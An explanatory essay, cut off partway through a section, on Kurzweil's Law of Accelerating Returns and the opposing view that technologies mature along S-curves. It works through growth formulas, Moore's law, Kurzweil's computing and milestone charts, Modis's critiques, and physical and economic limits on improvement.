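# Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns and the Maturity of Technologies: When Exponential Improvement Continues and When It Stops

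## Exponential growth, S-curves and what is being measured

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the Law of Accelerating Returns in 1999 and argued for it at length in a 2001 work of the same name. He claimed that technology improves exponentially, that the pace of improvement itself rises, and that whenever one method reaches its limits, another takes over. Opponents answer that every technology eventually matures, as railways and aircraft did.

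The two sides often use the same figures. Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, whose *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) replies to him, have both fitted curves to transistor counts, the spread of the internet and the output of the American economy, but made opposite forecasts. They disagree about which kind of curve the figures follow. Some of the wider argument also arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

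### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest if nobody touches the account. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, which for a true exponential never changes. With a starting value X0 and a doubling time T, the value after t years is

X(t) = X0 × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent a year. It increases by a factor of 32 in ten years, about 1,000 in twenty and nearly 33,000 in thirty.

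Exponential growth is easy to miss in its early stages. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it quadrupled from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also over two years, and the effect was conspicuous.

A logarithmic plot removes this illusion. On an ordinary graph, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic one they stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much paper as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential rises by the same factor every year, hence by the same distance every year, and that makes it a straight line. In symbols, the logarithm of the formula above is

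log X(t) = log X0 + (t/T) × log 2

which is the equation of a line, steeper when the doubling time is shorter. It follows that an exponential has no "knee", no date at which it suddenly takes off. Modis points out that the apparent knee on an ordinary graph slides forward or back when someone changes the vertical scale.

Kurzweil's claim goes further than a straight line. Double exponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises exponentially, so that doubling times keep shrinking. In Kurzweil's data, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. If the growth rate starts at g and itself grows at rate k, the formula becomes

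X(t) = X0 × e^((g/k) × (e^(kt) - 1))

with one exponential sitting inside the exponent of another. The difference is enormous. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, growing at a rate that would double it in two years, and suppose that this growth rate itself doubles every decade. After ten years the quantity stands at about 148, where the plain exponential has reached 32. After twenty years it stands at about 3.3 million, against 1,024. On a logarithmic plot, double exponential growth bends upward.

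### Growth with a ceiling

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its standard form is the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst developed in 1838 to describe population growth, as Wagenvoort recounts in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). The idea behind it is that growth depends on two things at once: how much there already is, and how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply in proportion to their number until they begin to run out of grass. As an equation for the rate of growth,

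dX/dt = a × X × (1 - X/M)

and the solution is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(-a(t - t0)))

Here M is the ceiling at which the curve flattens, and a sets the steepness. The midpoint t0 is the date when X reaches half of M and grows by the most per year. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so X grows almost exponentially at rate a. Long after t0, that term approaches zero and X approaches M.

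A hypothetical technology scores 1 on some measure today, and its score initially doubles every two years. One version improves without limit, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000. For the capped version, the growth rate a is about 0.347 per year, and the score reaches its midpoint of 500 just before year 20.

| Years from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
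| 16 | 256 | 204 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After ten years the gap is 3 percent, which ordinary noise in the data could hide. After thirty years the uncapped version is 34 times as large. Modis suggests that nobody can confuse the two curves once the exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve, which happens when the S-curve reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. In the example, this happens in the fifteenth year, at a value of roughly 130. That point is easy to find here because the ceiling is known. But *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that with real data, S-curves tend to forecast poorly until the observations pass the point where growth begins to slow.

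Whether a technology is accelerating depends on how its growth is measured. Between year 10 and year 20, the capped technology goes from gaining about 10 points a year to gaining about 87, so its curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic plot the curve flattens, because the percentage growth rate roughly halves over the same decade. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, notes that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed, and lists this among the recurring sources of error in reading S-curves. Kurzweil's claim of a rising exponential rate refers to percentage growth, which never rises on a logistic curve, even in its steepest years.

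The logistic curve is also more regular than most historical growth, because its slowdown mirrors its take-off. Wagenvoort compiled 120 growth trajectories, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones, and found that they were generally asymmetrical. The best-fitting curve grows fastest a little before the halfway mark and then takes longer to level off than it took to rise.

A technology reaches maturity when its measured performance, or its spread, has nearly stopped growing. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) describes maturity as a stage that lasts until another innovation replaces the technology or new features allow further development. The more cautious term "plateau" means a period without measurable improvement that may or may not end.

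### Performance, adoption and size

Whether a technology has levelled off depends on whether one measures its performance, adoption or size. Performance is how well the technology does its job, such as its speed or its cost per unit of output. Adoption is how many people or firms use it. Size is how much of it exists, such as miles of track or numbers of power stations. Any one of these can level off while another grows, because different factors limit them.

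Adoption of a technology cannot exceed 100 percent of its possible users. According to Wagenvoort, adoption spreads as a technology becomes cheaper, better understood and easier to get, then slows as fewer potential adopters remain. This would happen even if the technology kept improving forever. Once nearly every household has a television, the share of households with one stops rising, but manufacturers can still make the screens sharper and cheaper. Performance stops improving for other reasons, such as a physical limit, a cost that nobody will pay, or a lack of demand for anything better. A technology's size, meaning how much of it is in use, depends on how much people need, and it may shrink as performance improves if fewer, better machines can do the same work.

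Both camps have been careless about what their curves measure. Modis fits S-curves to transistors per microprocessor, cumulative American oil production, internet users, world population and deaths from AIDS, and treats them all as cases of one natural law. His conclusion that American internet use has reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population is about adoption and doesn't tell us how fast a connection can become. Kurzweil lists the number of internet hosts alongside the speed of computers and the shrinking of components, although the number of hosts can rise steeply without any single machine improving.

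Totals also need to be distinguished from yearly additions, as Tankwa too insists. Suppose the capped example describes a rail network with room for 1,000 miles. In year 30 it has 970 miles and looks finished to the passengers who use it every day, but construction firms now lay only about 10 miles a year, down from about 87 around year 20. A chart of total mileage therefore levels off, while a chart of new mileage shows a collapse.

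Performance figures spanning decades are hard to collect, and for some technologies they do not exist, so forecasters often use counts of patents or scientific papers instead. Glavackij and colleagues forecast the number of papers in each field, assuming that publishing activity reflects technical progress. That may be reasonable for a young field. But the number of papers can also fall because researchers have moved to another subject or firms have stopped publishing, and neither would show that the technology had stopped improving.

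### Paradigms, envelopes and Moore's law

Kurzweil writes that each paradigm, his term for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve and runs out. He counts five paradigms in computing up to 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits (many transistors on one piece of silicon). His Law of Accelerating Returns concerns the envelope, the curve of the best performance available at each date, whichever paradigm supplies it.

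The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in year 20, when the capped technology stands at 506, a rival method reaches the same level. The rival also doubles every two years but has a ceiling of one million. By year 30 the old method has reached 970 and the new one is near 16,000. The envelope follows the old method up to year 20 and the new one afterwards, and in year 30 it is only about one doubling behind the technology with no ceiling. On a logarithmic plot, it would look close to a straight line with a slight sag in the middle. It would also flatten below one million unless a third method appeared in time. The dispute over Kurzweil's law is largely about whether there is always a next method, and Modis maintains that envelopes are themselves S-curves with ceilings.

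Kurzweil cares most about the envelope for price-performance, which is how much performance a fixed sum buys. He plotted 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He prefers this measure to transistor counts because it also reflects clever design, such as having a machine work on several instructions at once. But price-performance can improve through either higher speed or lower prices. If a chip halves in price and its speed stays the same, its price-performance doubles without helping a user who needs the fastest possible machine.

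Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that this is a long-term trend, not a law of nature. The chemist Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew the original trend through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His argument was partly economic. A chip with too few components wastes its packaging, and a chip with too many is faulty too often, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

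In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and transistor counts since then have fit that figure closely. Transistors per microprocessor rose from 2,308 in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. The series is an envelope because, where several chips came out in one year, Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) shows only the one with the most transistors. Moore's 1965 prediction was a doubling every year, so the common remark that transistor counts have grown just as he predicted then gives him a little too much credit.

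Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not speed or price. People use the name for the progress of computing in general because for decades all three improved together. IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* explains that when engineers shrank a chip's features by a factor of k, they could fit k squared as many transistors into the same area, each transistor switched k times faster, and the heat given off per unit of area stayed about the same. This went on until the early 2000s. Transistor counts could keep doubling even if the price of each transistor stopped falling, and price-performance could keep improving through better design after transistors stopped shrinking. Neither the end of Moore's law, which Kurzweil expected by 2019, nor its continuation would therefore settle whether he is right.

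Kurzweil argues that technology will keep improving exponentially, and at a rising rate, through at least this century, because the envelope across paradigms keeps rising even as individual paradigms flatten. Modis and others hold that every technology has a ceiling, as do the envelopes, and that exponential growth is only the early part of an S-curve. Others accept that technologies generally mature but think information technology is an exception that can keep improving exponentially long after engines and vehicles have levelled off.

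## Kurzweil's case that progress accelerates

Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of evolution and argues that every evolutionary process speeds up because each stage builds on what the previous one produced. Once DNA gave living things a durable record of successful designs, natural selection worked faster. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use each generation of computers to design the next. If better tools help people build still better ones, the rate of improvement rises with the level already reached, and technology improves exponentially.

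As computing gets cheaper, people also find more uses for it and spend more on it, and some of that spending funds further research. Kurzweil therefore expects the percentage growth rate itself to rise, which would turn exponential growth into double exponential growth.

Progress could stall when a method reaches its limits, so Kurzweil needs a reason to expect a successor. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) says that as a paradigm matures, pressure usually builds for a replacement and research money flows towards it. By then the replacement is generally already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Sales in a niche like this help pay to develop a method that is not yet good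 enough for the main use.

Kurzweil's theory is about the growth of "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose. For a living thing the purpose is survival, and for a stock-trading program it is profit. More data does not necessarily mean more order, and a simple theory can have more order than a complicated one. Order has no unit, so nobody can plot it directly. Kurzweil instead uses the price-performance of computers and the spacing of major events in the history of life and technology as evidence.

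### Forty-nine machines

The chart of computing runs from the electromechanical equipment that processed the 1890 United States census to the personal computers of the 1990s. Between them are a relay-based British code-breaking machine from the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, and the transistor machines used in the first space launches. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upward instead of forming the straight line Kurzweil expected, as the doubling time shrank from three years to two and then to one. The industry took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding that much every day.

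He summarized the points in a formula. With S for calculations per second per $1,000,

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year - 1900)/100) - 11.00

S is 10 raised to an expression that has the year in an exponent, so the formula is a true double exponential. For $1,000, it gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. Its doubling time averages 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, and reaches 1.2 years in 2000. These figures agree well with the doubling times Kurzweil quotes.

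The chart's main strength is that it covers several technologies. Relay and vacuum-tube computers were already improving along a rising curve before Moore's law was proposed in 1965. That earlier progress cannot be explained by the popular account of Moore's law, in which chipmakers treat it as a target and spend whatever is needed to meet it. For this account, Kurzweil cites Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals".

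But the chart is weaker evidence for a general law than it looks. Kurzweil chose 49 "famous" machines, and machines often become famous because they were unusually good for their time. That is reasonable for tracing the best performance available at each date, though someone else's selection might produce a curve with a different shape. The chart's five paradigms also include only four transitions from one to the next. It is encouraging that all four succeeded, but four is a small number of cases on which to base the claim that a successor always arrives.

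In 2001 Kurzweil thought the sixth paradigm was obvious. He reasoned that chips were flat and the brain is three-dimensional, so circuits would become three-dimensional too. He was most hopeful about carbon nanotubes, and estimated that one cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon, optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. Having several candidates makes a successor more likely, but most of these were still in laboratories, whereas people were already buying transistors when they replaced vacuum tubes.

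### The mathematical model

Kurzweil supports the chart with a small model. Let V be the power of computing per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C1 × W

Computers in turn help people to add to that knowledge, at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = C2 × V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W, a quantity growing in proportion to itself, with the solution

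W = W0 × e^(C1 × C2 × t)

Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, but better tools alone do not raise the growth rate. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and he calls this assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects.

To get a rising growth rate, he adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at its own rate k, so that N = N0 × e^(kt). New knowledge now depends on how powerful each machine is and on how many machines people buy:

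dW/dt = C2 × N × V

Substituting for N and V, and writing g for the constant C1 × C2 × N0, gives

dW/dt = g × e^(kt) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is therefore g × e^(kt), which itself grows exponentially. Dividing both sides by W and integrating from time zero gives

W = W0 × e^((g/k) × (e^(kt) - 1))

This is a true double exponential.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but ends with a different formula:

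V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

He wrongly calls this a double exponential. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same factor. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, restates the model and repeats the mistake, describing a solution proportional to exp(Ct²) as double exponential.

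The table compares the formula Kurzweil fitted to the 49 machines with the simplification, whose constants are set so that the two agree in 1900 and 2000. The values are in calculations per second per $1,000.

| Year | Fitted formula | Its doubling time | Simplification with t² | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | 0.00001 | no growth yet |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 0.04 | 2.1 years |
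| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years | 2.5 billion | 1.0 years |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 0.35 years | 4 × 10^52 | 0.5 years |

The simplification is too low by a factor of about 29 in 1950, and by 2100 the two differ by a factor of more than half a million. Kurzweil drew his forecasts from the fitted formula, so the error did not affect them, but the derivation he published in 2001 does not produce the curve he had drawn. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his next book, corrects the derivation, using differential equations to reach a true double exponential.

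A more serious weakness is that Kurzweil assumes the second exponential, the growth in spending, and the accelerating growth rate follows directly from that assumption. Sandberg asks why spending should be independent of knowledge, when better technology presumably makes people richer. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, which is a modest and plausible change to the model, dW/dt would be proportional to W squared. Instead of growing very fast, W would become infinite at a finite date, which is impossible.

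In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil rejects equations that reach infinity, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. He also suggests that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Its total value is then proportional to n × log n, which is less than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed. Adding a term of this kind to the model gives dW/dt = W + W × ln W, whose solution is also a double exponential. But Sandberg, drawing on work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, points out that squaring the logarithm makes the solution reach infinity again.

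Small changes to Kurzweil's model that nobody can measure determine whether it gives a steady exponential, a double exponential or an explosion, and Kurzweil picks the version that matches his chart. That is a legitimate way to describe data, but it means the model adds little independent reason to expect the curve to continue. The model also includes no ceiling on growth and no paradigms. It assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, which economists who study research productivity dispute.

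### Rabbits in Australia

Kurzweil argues that progress can keep accelerating because an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". This is his reply to the usual objection that exponential growth stops when a resource runs out. His own example of the objection is the rabbits in Australia, which ran out of food and space. The first resource is the process's own growing order, since each stage supplies more powerful tools for the next. The second is the variety of its surroundings, which he calls chaos. This variety comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculates that this limit will not matter until after the twenty-first century.

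The distinction is fair, because ideas are not used up the way grass is when animals eat it. Sandberg similarly observes that physical growth must eventually slow, even for a civilization that colonizes space, because the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time. He finds an upper limit on knowledge much less obvious.

However, the acceleration in Kurzweil's own model depends on spending, which cannot exceed the size of the economy. His 2005 appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year. World output at the time was less than fifty trillion, so computation's share could double fewer than six times before it took up the whole economy. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Computing might still improve exponentially, but spending would do less to bend the line upward on a logarithmic plot.

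### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil's best-known figures come from a simpler claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of work at the current pace, but said the pace would rise enough to fit that work into 25 years.

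These figures depend on how one does the sum. Kurzweil's results follow if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and the third at eight times. In 25 years that makes

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100

years of progress, and the full century makes 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. But a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years spends most of each decade below its closing value. The total is then the area under the curve,

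(10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) - 1)

which comes to about 67 years of progress after 25 years and 14,800 after a century.

| Years of progress, at the rate of 2000 | Closing rate for each decade | Continuous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 | 67 |
| Twenty-first century | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| Twentieth century | 20 | 14 |
| Ratio of the two centuries | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With continuous doubling, a hundred years of progress takes about 30 years. Whether the doubling is continuous does not affect the claim that the twenty-first century will see a thousand times as much change as the twentieth, because ten doublings make a factor of 1,024.

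In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil restates the claim as twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, then the same again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If the interval kept halving, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't produce halving intervals. Successive twenty-year blocks of progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly and their total grows without limit, so progress would never become infinite. Bess's criticism therefore applies to Kurzweil's illustration but not to the assumption of a ten-year doubling.

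That assumption does not come from the computing chart. In the formula fitted to the 49 machines, the percentage growth rate takes about 57 years to double. The ten-year doubling applies instead to the amount of progress made per year, in units that Kurzweil never defines, and it amounts to ordinary exponential growth. To support it, he needs evidence about technology as a whole, which he looks for in history.

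### Milestones in evolution and history

Kurzweil calls his main historical chart "Countdown to Singularity", after his name for a future period in which technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly. The chart runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened and the vertical axis shows how long the next event took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the web.

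Because Kurzweil chose these events himself, he also plotted fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points were more scattered but followed the same line. Modis had already gathered such lists and condensed them into 28 "canonical milestones", which also fell on the line. Kurzweil concludes that the acceleration does not depend on who chose the events.

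Modis is frank about how much choice went into the data. Only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. Modis added the dates to a list supplied by the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. One came from an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class, and only Sagan's covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates. Modis then grouped 302 events into clusters and gave each cluster an average date, which introduced further distortions. For example, the asteroid impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

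More careful lists could correct these faults, but they would not remove a bias that all the compilers share. They lived in the twentieth century or later and knew its events best. Modis raises the possibility that there has been no acceleration at all. Fewer events stand out the further back people look, which "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". When an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, Modis wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years.

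The shape of the chart strengthens this worry. A straight line of this slope on two logarithmic scales means that the gap after each event is a fixed share of the time between that event and the present. In Modis's list the typical gap is about half of that time, whether the event is the first complex cells or the Industrial Revolution. Fading memory would produce the same pattern if people recalled roughly as many events from the last hundred years as from the hundred before, from the two hundred before that, and so on. A line like this always converges on the date when someone draws it. A scholar in 1500 who listed great world events, with plenty from recent decades and few from antiquity, could have drawn a similar chart that converged on 1500.

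Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made the related objection that such a chart always places the singularity just ahead. He cited the journalist Kevin Drum's extension of Kurzweil's line, which Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called "utterly invalid". Kurzweil argued that a straight line can be extended when the time axis is linear but not when it is logarithmic, and that the milestone charts show only that paradigm shifts have sped up in the past. This is a large concession, because it means the most dramatic charts in his book have no bearing on the future. It also doesn't answer the question of memory, which concerns the past.

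### Overdue milestones

Modis accepts that change has accelerated but thinks it follows a logistic S-curve. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all milestones were equally important. The change each one brought is then a constant divided by that time. When Modis plotted these values against the number of the milestone, they fit the rising half of a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of a logistic, but they fit an exponential nearly as well. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also treats the data as consistent with either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

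The two curves made very different forecasts, which is the main value of the exercise.

| Next milestones after the internet | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential trend implied a new milestone every six days by 2022. Modis wrote in 2012 that the first new milestone was already overdue, since nothing after the internet was an obvious candidate. Modis later reported, in an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that three should have arrived by 2018 but none had.

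This counts against anyone who extends the milestone chart, but in 2006 Kurzweil had already rejected doing so. Modis's curve grows exponentially with each successive milestone, and because the milestones get closer together, it reaches infinity on a date in the early 2020s, whereas Kurzweil's curves never reach infinity. A fairer test uses Kurzweil's claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. If the gap was fourteen years in 1990, as between the personal computer and the web, about eleven more innovations on the scale of the web should have followed by the end of 2026. A defender could count smartphones, gene editing and modern AI, but would have trouble finding eleven.

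Kurzweil could also reply that the length of a paradigm shift means the time an invention takes to spread. He uses both meanings in his writings. In 2004 he compared the printing press, which took about a century to come into wide use, with mobile phones, which took a few years. Adoption has sped up, but better communications and richer customers could have caused this even if major inventions came no more often than before.

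Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet. This milestone came ten years earlier than the S-curve had forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential had. The new study covers only human history, from the domestication of fire onward, and condenses 128 events into 14 milestones. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions. The four main lists came from Sagan, from Boyer, from Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz together, and from ChatGPT.

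With the new data, Modis still finds a bell-shaped curve, now near its peak, and expects the next milestone in about 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps that forecast and defends the assumption that milestones are equally important as a necessary simplification. But the gaps in the table of milestones do not show a slowdown. The gap from the Industrial Revolution to modern physics was 103 years, the next two were 46 years each, and the one from the internet to AI was 28, the shortest. The decline comes entirely from the future part of the fitted curve and cannot be tested for more than twenty years. For now, the milestones count against the rapid acceleration that Kurzweil claims, but they do not establish that progress has begun to slow.

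### "Not a physical law"

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they mainly argued that AI would not reach human level by 2045, because the necessary software would require a much deeper understanding of the brain. They also wrote that the Law of Accelerating Returns, on which the forecast rests, describes past rates of progress and, unlike a physical law, can stop holding.

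Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book. He answered the objection by saying that many scientific laws describe the combined result of a large number of smaller events. In thermodynamics, his example, physicists can predict the pressure and temperature of a gas with great precision without being able to predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, he argued, the overall price-performance of computing follows a predictable path even though nobody can tell which project or company will succeed.

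The comparison with a gas answers those who think that unpredictable inventors must make technology as a whole unpredictable. It gives less support to the claim that this particular trend will last. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and their differences average out because they move almost independently. Computer companies, by contrast, are few, copy one another and plan around shared targets. Physicists can also repeat an experiment on as many samples of gas as they like, while the history of computing has happened only once. The simple gas laws hold only under certain conditions, and physicists can predict when a cooling gas will turn into a liquid.

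The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction, extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output did not keep doubling at that rate. Kurzweil's argument is better than Adams's because he expects individual technologies to level off and explains how others replace them. But Fisher and Severini object that he treats a pattern in computer hardware as the purpose of the universe, and the Singularity as its destiny.

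Kurzweil was more cautious in his reply to Kelly. He wrote that even with a proper chart of price-performance, anyone who extends the line must first check that the paradigms needed to sustain it are available and will not saturate.

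## The case that every technology matures

People who expect every technology to mature point to several separate causes that slow improvement. Any one of these may be enough, even if inventors never run out of ideas. Kurzweil already accepts that such causes stop individual methods from improving, so his law fails only if at least some of them also stop the methods that come next.

### How improvement runs out

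Some limits are physical. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine or a car engine, turns part of the heat it receives into work and discards the rest. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the useful share has a maximum, which depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern notation,

maximum efficiency = 1 - Tcold/Thot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 600°C (873 kelvin) and cooling water at 27°C (300 kelvin) give a maximum of about 66 percent. An engine that already converts 45 percent of its heat could not improve by even half at those temperatures, however clever its design. The limit applies to pistons and turbines alike, so a new kind of heat engine does not escape it. Engineers can raise it by using hotter steam, but metals weaken as they get hotter. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, suspected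 that the strength of materials was what held back steam engines and several other old technologies.

Improvement can also stop because nobody wants more of it. Modis notes that there is no longer any demand for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Ayres describes how a saturated market also changes what firms work on. Once most customers own the product, a price cut of 10 percent may raise sales by less than 10 percent, so revenue falls. Firms standardize the product and buy specialized machines to make it as cheaply as possible. Any change to the design then makes those machines worthless, and the more a firm has spent on them, the less it wants to change anything. William Abernathy, who studied the car industry, called this the "productivity dilemma".

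Lack of demand is a serious problem for Kurzweil because it also prevents successor technologies from being developed. Nobody will pay to develop a new way of making calculators thinner. Modis expects the same to happen to computing, and thinks Kurzweil's ultimate speeds of 10^50 operations per second and beyond are too high by at least 25 orders of magnitude, mostly because people won't want them. But a calculator has to fit human fingers, whereas people have kept finding new uses for computing as it gets cheaper, and Modis gives no evidence that new uses are running out.

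The possibilities for improving a basic design can also run out. Devendra Sahal, who studied the history of the farm tractor, called such designs "technological guideposts". According to *Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System* (2010), Sahal pictured a mountain landscape in which the guideposts were sources high up and "innovation avenues" were the valleys below. Once a design succeeds, engineers improve it step by step, often by making it bigger or more powerful. This cannot go on indefinitely, because an object that changes size enough must also change its form. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy, but the cross-section that carries the load becomes only four times as large.

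*Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2010) uses Douglas's propeller airliners as an example. Between the DC-3 of 1936 and the DC-7 of 1956, Douglas doubled its airliners' speed and increased their range and take-off weight fivefold by scaling up the engines, wings and fuselage. But propellers work badly near the speed of sound, so much faster airliners needed a different kind of engine.

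A design reaching its limit is weak evidence against Kurzweil's law, because he expects successors like the jet engine. Cantley and Sahal (1979), in *Who Learns What?*, report that the fuel efficiency of tractors similarly rose throughout the century, even though each line of development eventually met a limit. Engineers got past these limits by redesigning the tractor, which usually made it more complex.

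That complexity may slow later improvement. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of linked components, in which a change to one affects the cost of others. On average, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts at innovation:

cost ∝ attempts^(-1/(d × γ))

Here d is the complexity of the design, which in the simplest case is the number of components that each change affects, and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. If γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1, but 32 times as many when d is 5. In this model, a complex technology improves more and more slowly for a given amount of effort, but it never stops improving or reaches a limit.

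Cost and public opposition can stop a technology that engineers know how to improve. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners and operated at a loss. Nuclear power met fierce opposition because, according to Modis, it grew much faster in the 1970s than coal, oil and gas had grown before it.

Modis also argues that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. One example is American road deaths, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s to about 1980, while the number of cars grew enormously. But deaths per car fell over that period, so safety was improving even though the death rate per person stayed flat. Modis doesn't explain how society would keep the rate near 24. His nuclear power example is more convincing, though it mainly concerns how many reactors people build, not how well they work.

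### Barriers and breakthroughs

Ayres used several of these causes to explain why progress comes in bursts. He compared inventors to the settlers of the American West, who stopped at a river or mountain range until someone found a way across, then moved quickly into the land beyond. A technology's life cycle runs from one breakthrough to the next barrier.

The rewards of improving a technology can be uneven, as they were in steelmaking. A furnace at about 1,100°C can smelt iron ore, but the resulting iron is brittle, and turning it into steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace's temperature from 1,300 to 1,350°C therefore brought little benefit, but raising it from 1,500 to 1,550°C made cheap steel possible, and with it skyscrapers and mass-produced cars. The next fifty degrees mattered much less.

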